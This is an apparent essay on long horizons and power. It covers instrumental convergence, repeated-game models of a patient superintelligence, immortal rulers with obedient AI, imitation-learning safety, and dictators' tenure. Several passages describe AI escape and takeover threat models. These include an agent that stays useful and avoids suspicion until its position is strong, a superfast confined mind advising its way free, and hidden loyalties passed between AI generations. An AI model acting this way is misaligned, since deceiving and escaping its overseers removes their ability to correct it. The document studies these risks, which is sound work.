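Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be unclear which option gives an agent more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. A second option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25% and leaves the others at about 8% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome will take the first option, while an agent that only wants to reach one outcome will take the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead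 of 11%. We can't predict which option an agent will take without knowing its goals.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. It may predict little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and even the strongest agent cannot hope to control everything.

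Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes and do not discount, so the horizon enters his argument indirectly. Near-absolute power may take a very long time to build. An agent that discounts at 5% a year values power it would gain in two centuries at less than 0.005% of its full value, while an agent that barely discounts values it almost fully. An agent with a long horizon therefore takes into account the kind of power that Tarsney thinks would tempt almost any agent. The long horizon doesn't make that power achievable, and an agent with good aims might want it for good ends or not want it at all.

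### How much foresight is worth

Caring about the far future is of little use to an agent that cannot predict it. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that superior intelligence gives diminishing returns in long-range strategy. Large social systems contain many hard-to-predict agents, and small differences grow until even the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. For example, if forecasting errors double every year, a forecaster who starts with a thousand times more precise information can predict only about ten years further ahead.

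Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to be most useful for work that people can check when it is finished, such as software or a bridge design. They call systems that do only this kind of work "short-term AI". In a conflict with an AI that makes its own long-range plans, people would have short-term AI on their side, and Barak and Edelman doubt that the long-range AI would have a decisive advantage.

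Barak and Edelman compare an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser can recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this will increase market share, and a human manager can check whether it did. The chief executive follows a strategy that pays off only if the firm sticks to it for years and that nobody can justify step by step. The firm's owners would have to trust it blindly, and Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies would be worth that trust.

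Swedish army entrance tests are cited as evidence that strategy depends less on raw intelligence. Doctors scored an average of 7.4, compared with 6.7 for the heads of firms with at least 250 employees, who earned about three times as much. But the heads of medium-sized firms scored 6.2 and those of the smallest firms 5.8, so ability seems to go with larger responsibilities.

Their essay dates from the time of GPT-3, when reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, had achieved little outside games. Developers now use it to train agents that finish software projects on their own. But these projects take hours or days, so completing them doesn't show whether an AI could direct a strategy over years.

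The larger difficulty is that some long-range plans need very little foresight. An agent following the waiting strategy only has to stay useful, avoid suspicion and notice when its position has become strong. It can do all this without predicting elections, inventions or wars. Similarly, a fund can grow for a century without its manager knowing what will happen in that time. Chaos is a good reason to doubt elaborate plans, but a much weaker reason to doubt simple ones that leave the details until later.

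### When patience supports cooperation

The theory of repeated games gives economists a more hopeful view of patience. Suppose two players meet repeatedly, and in each round they can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 3. If both cheat, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the other player earns 0. In a single round, a player earns more by cheating, whatever the other player does.

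Repetition changes this if each player cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats for ever. With a discount factor γ, cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 - γ). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 - γ). The two are equal at γ = 0.5, so any player more patient than that does better by cooperating. At γ = 0.99, cooperation is worth 300 and cheating 104. (Patience makes cooperation possible here, not certain. If each player expects the other to cheat in every round, neither gains by cooperating, however patient they are.)

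Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, extends this hope to a superintelligence that nobody can punish and that cares nothing for people. Suppose it wants zinc, and people produce it. The AI can seize everything at once, after which people have little reason to produce more. Or it can take a share each year, as a ruler collects taxes, and leave people enough to make it worth their while to continue. If S is what it gets from seizing everything, T is the yearly tax and s is what it can take each year after a seizure, it prefers to tax when

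γ(S - s) ≥ S - T.

For example, if S = 100, T = 20 and s = 5, the AI will tax people when its discount factor is 0.84 or more, while a less patient AI will ruin them.

In a version of the model with several AIs, people can move to a rival's territory, and the threat of losing them restrains each AI in the same way. In another version, the AI can deal with people only once. People then produce only what they need to live on, so there is little to steal, and a patient enough AI pays in advance to get more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

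An agent built to last a million steps may still plan only a hundred steps ahead, so a superintelligence may not be as patient as Thompson expects, even if it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. The protection that patience provides is also rather bleak, since Thompson acknowledges that the model fits a patient slave owner who provides food, healthcare and education only as long as these increase output.

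Most importantly, the AI has to gain more from keeping people than from replacing them. Thompson argues that even if the AI were better at producing zinc, its computing power would have better uses, so it should leave zinc to people. The argument accounts for the AI's time but not for the land and energy that people use. If machines on the same land would yield 25 a year after a seizure, then s is 25, which is more than the tax of 20, and the condition fails however patient the AI is.

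### When one side can end the game

In the repeated game, a player who cheats fears how the other player will respond in later rounds. That fear disappears if the cheater can permanently remove the other player.

Suppose that an attack always succeeds, and that the attacker loses 10 this round but gets 4 in every later round because it no longer has to share anything. With a discount factor of γ, the attack is worth -10 + 4γ/(1 - γ), while continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 - γ). The attack is worth more than cooperation once γ is above 13/14, or about 0.93. A very patient player therefore attacks where a moderately patient one would cooperate, because it gives more weight to the rounds after the victory.

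Either of two changes to the example would restore peace. If a failed attack left the attacker with nothing, even an extremely patient player would need more than a 75% chance of winning to justify attacking. And if the attacker could earn only 2 a round alone, it would never attack, because it would earn more with its partner alive.

McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, studied this reversal with a model and a laboratory experiment. Two sides compete for a prize of 100 points in each round. In the first round, each pays 30 points for the means to defend its claim, such as weapons or lawyers. If they settle, they split the prize and each keeps paying 30 points every round. If they fight, the fight destroys 30 points of the first prize, and a coin toss decides the winner. The winner keeps the whole prize from then on and no longer pays for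 defence.

The probability that the game continues after each round serves as the discount factor. The table shows the points each side can expect.

| Chance of another round | Settle | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 1/3 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 |

The students in the experiment played for real money, with a 0, 0.5 or 0.75 chance that the game would continue. They chose to fight far more often when the game was likely to continue. Raising the chance from 0.5 to 0.75 made a clear difference in only one of the three sessions, perhaps because those students were more cautious. An earlier model in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) also implies that conflict becomes more wasteful as the two sides value the future more.

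Much of the temptation to fight comes from having to keep spending on defence. McBride and Skaperdas show that fighting is the better choice when the chance of another round exceeds D/(D + E), where D is what the fight destroys and E is what both sides together spend on defence in each round. With D = 30 and E = 60, the threshold is one third. If the two sides could protect themselves with a tenth of the spending, it would rise to 83%, and if they needed to spend nothing, they would never fight. Reducing what people and a powerful AI must spend to guard against each other might therefore keep the peace, even if neither trusted the other.

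Another danger arises when the balance of power is shifting. Suppose two states share a resource worth 1 a year, and the declining state would have a 50% chance of winning a war for it this year but only a 20% chance from next year on. If it waits, it loses an expected 0.3 a year from then on. The rising state would like to promise restraint, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger. The most it can offer is therefore the whole resource this year, which is only 0.5 more than the declining state could expect from war that year. Ignoring the cost of fighting, the declining state should attack now if its discount factor is above 0.625.

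Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) tested a model of this kind in the laboratory, also with real money. Bargaining broke down more often when players were more likely to meet again, especially once they had experience with the game.

As people come to depend more on an AI, they lose power relative to it. They would have a strong reason to limit the AI early, while they still could, unless they were so short-sighted that they preferred the near-term benefits and let the opportunity pass. An AI that meant no harm would therefore have something to gain from limits it could not later remove. Thompson suggests that even a selfish AI might accept some limits, because people produce more when they expect to keep what they make.

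## Thought experiments: giving superintelligence to a person who never dies

Laboratory games last an afternoon, so looking a thousand years ahead requires an imagined case. Suppose a nurse called Daniel, a decent man who is kind to his patients and pays his debts, stops ageing and gains the power of a superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Should we expect a good world after a thousand years, or after a million?

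The question has no standard form or single author. People have asked parts of it about enhanced humans, copied minds, obedient machines and conquerors. Daniel might become superintelligent himself, or keep his ordinary mind and have a superintelligent AI that does whatever he asks.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had hoped that enhancing people would prove clearly safer than building intelligent machines, but in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) he ended up unsure. Millions of years of evolution have led people to treat competition as deadly, and he thought a mind designed from scratch might be much kinder than one that inherited this tendency.

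### Changing one thing at a time

Daniel's case differs from ordinary life in four ways: his lifespan, his power, his intelligence and the lack of outside checks, since other people can't stop or replace him. The table first shows an ordinary nurse with these changes made one at a time, then the full case with each one left out in turn.

| Change | Ordinary Daniel with only this change | Full case without this change |
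|---|---|---|
| No ageing | A nurse with a very long career | A ruler who can still do permanent harm within decades |
| Great power | An official whom voters or courts can remove | An unageing genius with few means of doing harm |
| Superintelligence | A brilliant nurse | A ruler who may not understand what he sets in motion |
| No outside checks | A hermit whom the law cannot reach | A ruler whose mistakes other people can correct |

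Most of the danger seems to come from great power that nobody can check. Ending Daniel's ageing adds little danger, either by itself or in the full case.

In practice, though, one change tends to bring the others with it. A mortal ruler who controlled a superintelligence could ask it to cure ageing. Intelligence can also lead to power. Vinge thought it impractical to confine a superhuman mind, and imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers. Given a few years of his own time (five would be less than three minutes for the jailers), the prisoner could come up with helpful advice that would also set him free.

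A long life can itself bring power if only one person has it. At 3% a year above inflation, $1,000 grows to about $7 quadrillion in a thousand years, which is more than the world's total wealth today, though governments would presumably notice the fortune before it grew that large. Daniel would not have this advantage if everyone else had stopped ageing too.

Superintelligence could also remove the main check on a ruler. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group might seize power, points out that even dictators now depend on other people to stay in office. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders. If AI systems loyal to the ruler replaced them, he would no longer need their consent.

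A mind that thinks fast enough can change a great deal in a short time. At a million times human speed, Daniel would live through a thousand years in less than nine hours, so whatever the judge fears a millennium of power will do to his character may happen by his first evening. Vinge doubted that an ordinary mind could stand this for long, and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which the mind would experience as tens of thousands of years.

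The effect of lifespan also depends on who would hold the power if Daniel died. Suppose that one in twenty apparently decent people would rule badly, and that each mortal ruler lasts fifty years. Over a thousand years, there is a 5% chance that a single immortal ruler rules badly, and a 64% chance that at least one of twenty successive mortals does. The expected number of bad years is fifty in both cases. If later rulers can repair the damage, death mainly prevents any one bad reign from lasting a thousand years. If the damage is permanent, frequent changes of ruler are more dangerous than a single immortal ruler. The comparison assumes that an immortal ruler doesn't get worse with time, and that bad rulers don't choose bad successors.

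### Patience and values

How dangerous Daniel is also depends on how far ahead he looks and on what he wants.

| | Good values | Bad values |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Cares for people now, but runs down resources and tolerates risks of extinction | Plunders the world, and may destroy himself along with it |
| Far-sighted | Can build something good that lasts, but may entrench a mistake | Keeps a bad world going on purpose |

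Short sight can do more harm than people expect, even in someone with good values. Suppose Daniel cares equally about everyone alive but discounts future welfare at a yearly rate d. He controls a fixed stock of an irreplaceable resource, and each doubling of the amount people use in a year adds the same amount to their welfare. His best plan is to use a fraction d of the remaining stock every year.

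Suppose that a new technology would make everyone's life 10% better for as long as humanity lasts, but each year would have a chance x of killing everyone. If there is no other risk of extinction, the discounted value of the future is 1/d without the technology and 1.1/(d + x) with it. Daniel should therefore accept the technology if x is less than a tenth of his discount rate d.

| Discount rate | Stock left after 1,000 years | Highest yearly risk of extinction he accepts | Chance that humanity survives 1,000 years at that risk |
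|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 10^-13 of it | 0.3% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.01% | 90% |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% | 0.00001% | 99.99% |

At every discount rate, the immortal person accepts up to a nearly 10% chance of extinction within his effective horizon. If he is more patient, he accepts the same risk over a longer period.

Unlike a mortal ruler, Daniel would have to live with the shortages himself. This helps only a little, because at a discount rate of 3% a year he gives his comfort in 300 years about a ten-thousandth of the weight he gives his comfort today.

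He could do any of this without being selfish or cruel, so better ordinary values would not prevent it. The thought experiment starts with someone whom his neighbours would call decent, and the telephone polls suggest that many such people discount future lives, though one could argue that a truly good person would not discount them at all.

A far-sighted Daniel poses a different danger. Suppose he is wrongly certain that animals or conscious machines do not matter. The more he cares about the year 500,000, the more reason he has to protect his plans from later rulers and his own future doubts.

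But patience also gives Daniel a reason to check his plans first. Suppose he is 90% sure that his plan is right, and a long enough study would give him one he could be 99% sure of. If he counts each of the next million years equally, the study is worth doing even if it takes 90,000 years and nothing good happens in the meantime. If he discounts at 3% a year, the study is worth doing only if it takes less than about three years. So the far-sighted ruler to worry about is one who doesn't suspect he might be wrong. If Daniel were already 99% sure of his plan, he would see nothing to gain from the study.

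If his values are bad, it is harder to say whether patience makes things worse. A patient tyrant may ruin the world less quickly than a short-sighted one, but he may also keep his victims alive and under control for much longer.

### Copies of people

Some people who work on AI safety have considered uploads as a route to safe superintelligence. An upload is software that reproduces a person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has uploaded a human being. An upload would not age, and its owner could copy it, back it up and run it faster, so uploading Daniel would be a very direct way to make him an immortal agent.

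Critics object that someone can have human desires without caring about other people's desires, and they give Stalin as an example. Most people have a conscience, but they put themselves and their families first, which is why societies need courts and locks. An agent fit to hold absolute power would want nothing for itself, and even devoted parents don't meet that standard. They conclude that nobody should trust even uploads of the best people with superhuman abilities.

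They add that uploads would not be aligned with one another either. If uploads could improve their own intelligence, a kind one would be helpless once a ruthless one had overtaken it. On this view, people would need a trustworthy AI to police the uploads, so they could not avoid the problem of building one by uploading.

Such selflessness seems a reasonable standard for an agent that nobody can stop, though nobody expects it of a surgeon or a prime minister, because other people can stop them. Supporters of uploading therefore suggest starting with a group of uploads who would enforce rules on each other, as people do now. This would restore outside checks only while the members stayed roughly equal in power, and it would not protect copies that someone ran and mistreated on a private computer.

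Another proposal treats alignment as a kind of uploading. A person's values depend on her memories, her relationships and her way of thinking, so an AI might need a model of her nearly as detailed as an upload to know what she would want in every new situation. If so, any method that made an AI serve her perfectly would gradually copy her, and it might be simpler to aim for a copy from the start. The proposal covers only one person at a time, and leaves the copies to settle their disagreements as people do.

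A copy of a person matches her only at first. If it runs a thousand times faster than she does, it will have lived a thousand years after one calendar year, and it may no longer care about what she cares about. Supporters reply that people usually approve of how their values have changed. That is weak evidence, because the people approving already hold the new values. It would be better to ask the earlier self, who might be horrified.

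The copy could keep studying the original and correct itself to match her. But if she doesn't age, her values will also change over the centuries. Someone would have to decide whether the copy should follow what she wanted when she made it or what she wants now.

Vinge thought that a person who lived forever would have to either stagnate or change drastically. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person", while one that kept growing might eventually feel little for the person it had once been. In a later interview, Wired's *Singular Visionary* (1995), he said it was strange to ask for 10,000 years of life with a mind of human capacity.

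If Vinge is right, Daniel's decency today is poor evidence of how he would behave in the year one million. By then he would either be repeating himself or have changed so much that he was no longer Daniel. A Daniel who repeated himself might be the safer ruler, since he would at least be predictable. But Vinge gives no evidence for his figure of a few thousand years, and a man who forgot most of what he had done might never run out of things that seemed new.

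### Machines that act like people

An AI can also learn to behave like a person without copying anyone's brain. An imitation learner studies records of what people have done and tries to act as they would. Cohen and Hutter (2024), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced imitation learner would be unlikely to cause human extinction. A system that gained total control over humanity and then let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a person, because no human has ever gained such control and very few who did would let everyone die.

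Much of their paper responds to the worry that a process inside such a system might try to seize the world's resources to improve its predictions. To predict a person well, the program may have to choose what to pay attention to, and its training might produce an internal process that makes these choices in order to be accurate.

Cohen and Hutter reply that making an accurate prediction is a short-term goal, which gives much less reason to seek power than a long-term one. They also argue that the process would not learn that it could affect the outside world. Before each prediction is finished, its choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation. A model in which they affect only the computation therefore fits the evidence so far, and is simpler than one that also includes outside effects. So the process should adopt the simpler model and have no reason to look for a way out.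 This is plausible, but it depends on how strongly training favours simple models, which would be hard to check in a finished system.

In an online reply to Cohen and Hutter, Matthew Barnett accepts their conclusion but not their main argument. He points out that nobody has controlled all of humanity because nobody has been able to, so there is "zero data" on what people would do if they could. He expects imitators to be safe because he doubts they would become that powerful, which gives no reason to trust their motives if they did.

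Vasco Grilo defends the argument by pointing out that extra wealth matters less to people the more they have. Someone with $10 million has little reason to take big risks to reach $10 trillion, and a good imitator would share that caution. Barnett answers that many people would take the $10 trillion without broad consent if they could keep and spend it, and he would be surprised if the share were below 10%. At 10%, a group of ten people chosen at random would have a 65% chance of including at least one such person. Geoffrey Miller adds in the same discussion that some extremists want most or all of humanity dead, so much depends on whom the AI imitates.

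Even if the argument about extinction is sound, it doesn't settle Daniel's case, because an imitator could rule badly for a million years without killing everyone. It would also have nobody to imitate for most of that time, because no human has lived much past 120. To act as a person would in the 900th year of a reign, it would have to extrapolate from people who had never reigned for even a century.

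*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and asks a human demonstrator for help less and less often. The paper proves an upper limit on the probability of an event with the imitator in charge, if that event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout. The imitator is therefore safe only if the demonstrator is. If Daniel had a 30% chance of doing something terrible within a thousand years, a perfect imitation of him would too.

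Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict AI systems that plan over the long term, and to treat systems that imitate people more leniently. That distinction would be harder to draw for a system imitating a far-sighted person, since it would also have to act on that person's long-term plans.

Today's chatbots are not pure imitators, because developers train them to predict text and then train them further by rewarding good answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the original predictions. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty may fail to keep an advanced system's behaviour acceptable.

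### A conqueror after a thousand years

Suppose the holder is someone who isn't decent to begin with, such as Genghis Khan, and he has an obedient superintelligence and a body that doesn't age. Few people would expect his first century to go well, but they disagree about what he would want after a thousand years.

The optimists think that secure power would remove the causes of much of the cruelty of past rulers, who feared rivals, wanted other people's land and labour, and heard lies from frightened advisers. A ruler with a superintelligence could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing himself. He would probably also want good company, which is hard to get from people who can only obey. After a thousand years of flattery, he might set some people free so that he could have equals.

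This assumes he stays human, keeps other people around and remains able to change his mind. In his first month, he could have the AI remove his capacity for pity or prevent him from ever having second thoughts. He could replace the rest of humanity with artificial friends who shared all his opinions. A bigot who spends a thousand years among other bigots may never meet anything that challenges his views. The group might lose interest in its prejudice once it had nobody left to despise, but the people it had locked away might wait centuries for that to happen.

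Some of the optimism rests on how much time the conqueror has. On any given day, he might ask his AI whether he has been wrong all along. If the daily chance is 1 in 100,000, there is a 97% chance that he asks within a thousand years. But if his habits harden and the daily chance halves every ten years, there is only about a 5% chance that he ever asks.

He also has endless opportunities to do something terrible that he can't undo. Suppose that each year he has a chance g of setting the world permanently on a good course and a chance b of ruining it permanently. If both chances are small and stay constant, the probability that the good outcome comes first is

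g/(g + b).

With g = 0.3% and b = 0.1%, this is 75%. One or the other will almost certainly have happened within about a thousand years, so giving him a million years would hardly change the odds. A long life makes it nearly certain that he will do something permanent, but doesn't make what he does more likely to be good. If he is most dangerous just after his victory, while he is still angry and afraid, he may ruin the world before he has had time to improve.

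An obedient AI could help the immortal person by warning him before he did anything irreversible. But it is unclear whether obedience means following his orders as given or doing what he would want after more thought. He might give an order in a rage that he would withdraw after five days of thought, and what he would want after years of studying ethics might depend on which books he read first. If the AI follows every order, he can order it to stop warning him. If it overrules him for his own good, the outcome depends more on the AI's values than on his.

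### What intuition can show

The judge's reaction to these cases is weak evidence about what Daniel or the conqueror would do. Her intuitions and the evidence of Daniel's decency both come from ordinary human conditions. The description may also influence her, since a nurse who never dies sounds safer than an emperor who never dies, even if they are the same man.

Comparing cases is more useful because it helps her find out what her verdict depends on. If letting other people stop Daniel reassures her, but making him mortal does not, she is mainly worried about unchecked power. She can learn this without knowing what a man would be like after a thousand years.

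It is less clear that the judge can imagine the case at all. She may just be picturing Daniel as he is now, but richer. Vinge reports that science-fiction writers, who imagine the future for a living, came to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set stories about superhuman minds millions of years ahead, but the more seriously they took such minds, the less far ahead they could predict.

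She can at least check whether the length of time affects her answer. Suppose she is 90% confident that the world will be good after a thousand years of Daniel's rule. If each further millennium brings the same risk of permanent ruin, her confidence for a million years should be 0.9^1000, or about 2 in 10^46. If she still says 90%, she may be treating both periods as "a very long time", as people seem to do with 500 and 5,000 years. Or she may believe nearly all the danger comes in the first thousand years, because the world will have settled into a lasting state by then. That belief is coherent, but she would need a reason to expect a ruler's values and institutions to stop changing.

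## What death does to power and to fixed values

Rulers have always died, which is one reason no ruler's values have lasted a million years. Successors keep some of those values and change the rest. A cure for ageing would weaken this source of change, but how much depends on what else removes rulers and whether a ruler's aims can last without a living ruler.

### A button in the past

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Against immortality?*, imagines a button that would have stopped people ageing or dying of disease 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 years ago. He doesn't want to press it, although it would have prevented many tragic deaths and people might have looked further ahead. For most of history food limited the population, so more people would have died of hunger or violence instead. He also points out that many repressive dictators die of natural causes. He thinks that if none of them had aged,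 one would have been much more likely to conquer the world and keep it for ever.

He has similar worries about the present. He would press a button that made lives 10% or 50% longer, but he would hesitate over one that made them a hundred times longer. He would probably like to see a world without death eventually, though he isn't sure.

### How dictators lose power

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to measure how much ageing does to remove dictators, as Wiblin and Harris report in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (2018). He took databases of political leaders, with ratings of how authoritarian they were, and fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for studying survival. In its simplest form, a leader's yearly chance of losing power is

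h₀(t) × e^(βa).

Here t is the number of years in office, and h₀(t) is the risk common to all leaders who have lasted that long. The leader's age is a, and β measures how much each extra year of age raises the risk. For any one leader, t and a rise together. The model can separate their effects because leaders take office at different ages, which allows comparison of a 45-year-old and a 75-year-old who have both ruled for ten years. To estimate what would happen without ageing, one lets t rise while holding a fixed.

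Sandberg found that authoritarian rulers now stay in power for about twelve years on average, and would stay only four years longer if they didn't age. A new dictator is in great danger because he has many enemies. The risk falls as he gets rid of them, stays low for a while and then slowly rises, partly because of age. But few dictators die of natural causes. Most are brought down by the people around them, who want the job themselves and may get tired of waiting.

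The economist Bryan Caplan had told the same podcast that an unageing Stalin would have had an 80% chance of still ruling Russia in 2018. That implies a removal risk of about 0.34% a year over the 65 years after 1953, when he died. An average reign of sixteen years implies a risk of about 6% a year, which would give Stalin a 2% chance of lasting until 2018. But Stalin was not an average dictator, since he had killed most of his rivals by 1953.

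The four-year figure is rough. Five years after the interview, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long report on whether AI could make values permanent, still listed the full analysis as forthcoming. Past records may also be a poor guide. Nyrup says in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Nyrup attributes this mainly to longer lives and to dictators getting better at avoiding removal. If associates now remove fewer dictators, old age must remove a larger share, and a cure for ageing would add more than the older records suggest.

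A dictator's death may not change much. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, counted 55 dictators, eleven of them aged 69 or older, and argued that their deaths would probably leave their regimes in place. They found that death in office, unlike most changes of leader, does not give a regime's opponents an opening. If so, a cure for ageing would prolong the rule of individual dictators more than it would prolong dictatorship itself.

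Yet a regime can survive its leader and behave quite differently afterwards. The Chinese Communist Party outlived Mao and then dismantled much of his economic system. Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in both the Soviet Union and communist China.

Longer lives might even improve some dictators. *No Country for Old Men* uses data on dictators from 116 countries and finds that growth slows as a dictator's time horizon shortens, whether because death or overthrow is approaching. An unageing dictator would have more reason to invest, like the patient superintelligence in Thompson's model, which taxes people rather than robbing them. Nyrup links the rising age of dictators to lower growth, more repression and more international conflict. A cure for ageing would help if old dictators do harm because they expect to die soon, but it would make things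 worse if they do harm because they have held power for decades.

### The ruler who is never removed

Cotton-Barratt found Sandberg's result only somewhat reassuring, because he worries more about the rare dictator than the average one. He doubts that the records are rich enough to show whether, say, 2% of dictators could work out how to keep an unbreakable hold on their country for a thousand years or more.

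The arithmetic supports him. In records of 500 dictators, that 2% would be ten people. If each of the ten ruled for thirty years and then died of old age, the records would contain 300 years of their rule without an overthrow. That is too little to distinguish an annual risk of overthrow of 1% from one of 1 in 10,000, and a statistician wouldn't know which ten dictators to look at. Without ageing, the ten would rule for an average of 100 years at the higher risk and 10,000 years at the lower. At the lower risk, the average reign of all 500 would be about 216 years, even if the other 490 lasted only sixteen.

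Such rulers would also accumulate. Imagine a country where one dictator always follows another, each lasting sixteen years, except that each has a 2% chance of being impossible to remove. The chance that the country is stuck with one would be about 12% after a century and 72% after a thousand years. As long as dictators age, even the unremovable ones make way within decades. (The 2% is only an example. Nobody knows the real figure, and it could be zero.)

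Matt Brooks, replying to Cotton-Barratt online, expects good people to win this contest. He argues that a cure would also keep the world's best minds alive, and that they cooperate better than dictators and are less likely to die violently. Cotton-Barratt answered that a dictator might attack those people first.

Brooks's point that people would die during the wait is harder to answer. Sandberg told Wiblin and Harris that 100,000 people die of age-related conditions every day, or 7.3 billion over 200 years. Brooks supposes, with numbers he admits are made up, that delaying the cure by 200 years would cut the chance of permanent tyranny from 0.4% to 0.39%. The delay would then be worthwhile only if the tyranny were at least as bad as 73 trillion early deaths. At about 130 million births a year, it would take about 560,000 years for that many people to be born. On these numbers, someone who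 cares only about the next thousand years should want the cure at once, while someone who counts each of the next million years equally might prefer to wait.

### Replacing the henchmen

If associates remove most dictators, it matters a great deal whether dictators will keep needing them. *AI-enabled coups* warns that loyal AI systems could replace even a leader's closest allies and do the work of anyone who went on strike.

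This would make ageing much more important. Suppose that, apart from ageing, three quarters of a dictator's risk of removal comes from associates, and the rest from foreign armies, uprisings and accidents. The next table gives the average reign in years, based on Sandberg's averages and with every risk held constant over time.

| Threats other than ageing | Average reign with ageing | Average reign without ageing |
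|---|---|---|
| All of them | 12 | 16 |
| None from associates | 27 | 64 |
| None from associates, and a tenth of the rest | 45 | 640 |

Ending ageing adds only four years in the top row, because something else usually removes the dictator first, but it adds nearly six hundred in the bottom row. Sandberg's result is therefore reassuring only as long as the dictator's associates remain dangerous to him.

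Some current rulers are interested in life extension. *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (Semafor, 2025) reports that a live microphone at a Beijing parade in September 2025 picked up Xi Jinping saying that people could soon live to 150 and Vladimir Putin saying that repeated organ transplants could bring "immortality".

Political scientists disagree about whether AI can free a ruler from his subordinates. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes the trap that rulers would like to escape. A brilliant general wins wars but is also the person best placed to stage a coup, so dictators often appoint loyal mediocrities and then govern badly. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier think AI might help by replacing subordinates or by watching them, for instance by flagging a change in an official's spending without relying on informants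 who have interests of their own. Gunitsky also retells a fable by Stanisław Lem in which a robot king has himself extended into every corner of his capital so that nobody is left to betray him, but his dreams start plotting when he falls asleep.

In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) expects surveillance to root out the officials who now protect democracy by leaking, refusing orders or working slowly, unless democracies create new legal protections. In *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) replies in effect that "seeing is not enforcing". A camera can identify a protester, but someone still has to arrest her, and that person can shirk, disobey or change sides.

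Events in Iran support Lian's argument. The government installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but the cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026. The regime still needed people who were willing to shoot. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), it survived through extreme violence, with live ammunition, foreign militias and perhaps more than 30,000 deaths.

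Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that better software cannot solve the problem of false alarms. Suppose one citizen in 10,000 is a real threat to the regime and a surveillance system is right 99% of the time. In a population of a million, the system will correctly flag 99 people and wrongly flag about 10,000. The police must then either ignore most of the alarms or act on them and make thousands of new enemies.

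That argument works for large populations but much less well for a ruler's inner circle. If a ruler has 200 close associates and ten of them are plotting, the same system will flag about ten plotters and two innocent people. A ruthless ruler could get rid of all twelve. So false alarms least protect the insiders who, according to Sandberg, bring down most dictators. These insiders do have other protections, since skilled plotters know what the system looks for, and a loyal minister who fears a false alarm has a reason to strike first.

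Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides assuming different AI systems. The sceptics mostly describe rulers who still have to send people to make arrests. *AI-enabled coups* assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts and robots that can replace soldiers. Both could be right about their own case. If so, a ruler's associates would remain a check on his power until machines could use force, and keep each other running, without human help.

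Even then, the ruler would depend on whoever built the machines. The same report warns that the head of an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty that each generation of AI passes to the next, and eventually to military robots. A dictator who replaced his generals with such robots could be betrayed by the head of that company instead of by any of his generals. The AI might also have aims of its own and take power for itself.

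### Storing a goal for a million years

A ruler's aims might also last without the ruler. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask whether an institution could pursue fixed goals for millions of years. They argue that it could, assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They say little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

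The institution has to store its goals in some form, and writing is a poor one. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible, for example, what they would have thought about a new technology. An AI could spend years discussing with the founders how their goals apply to unusual cases, and later officials could consult it. If mind uploading became possible, the institution could keep the founders' own minds.

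A stored mind is a very long string of digits, and digits can be copied exactly. Suppose the mind takes up 10^15 bits and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. A single copy would pick up about a billion errors in the first year. But if the institution keeps nine copies, compares them once a year and restores each bit to the majority value, an error survives only if the same bit flips in at least five copies in the same year. The chance of this happening anywhere in the mind over a million years is about 1 in 8 million. Engineers know more efficient methods, and similar ones can protect calculations as well as storage.

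This works only if errors in different copies are independent. A meteor that hits the building would destroy all nine copies at once, so the institution has to spread them across the world. Only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that natural disasters have a 1-in-10,000 chance of ending human civilisation in a century. At that rate, a civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. AI should do better, because large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight, and computers can run on nuclear power.

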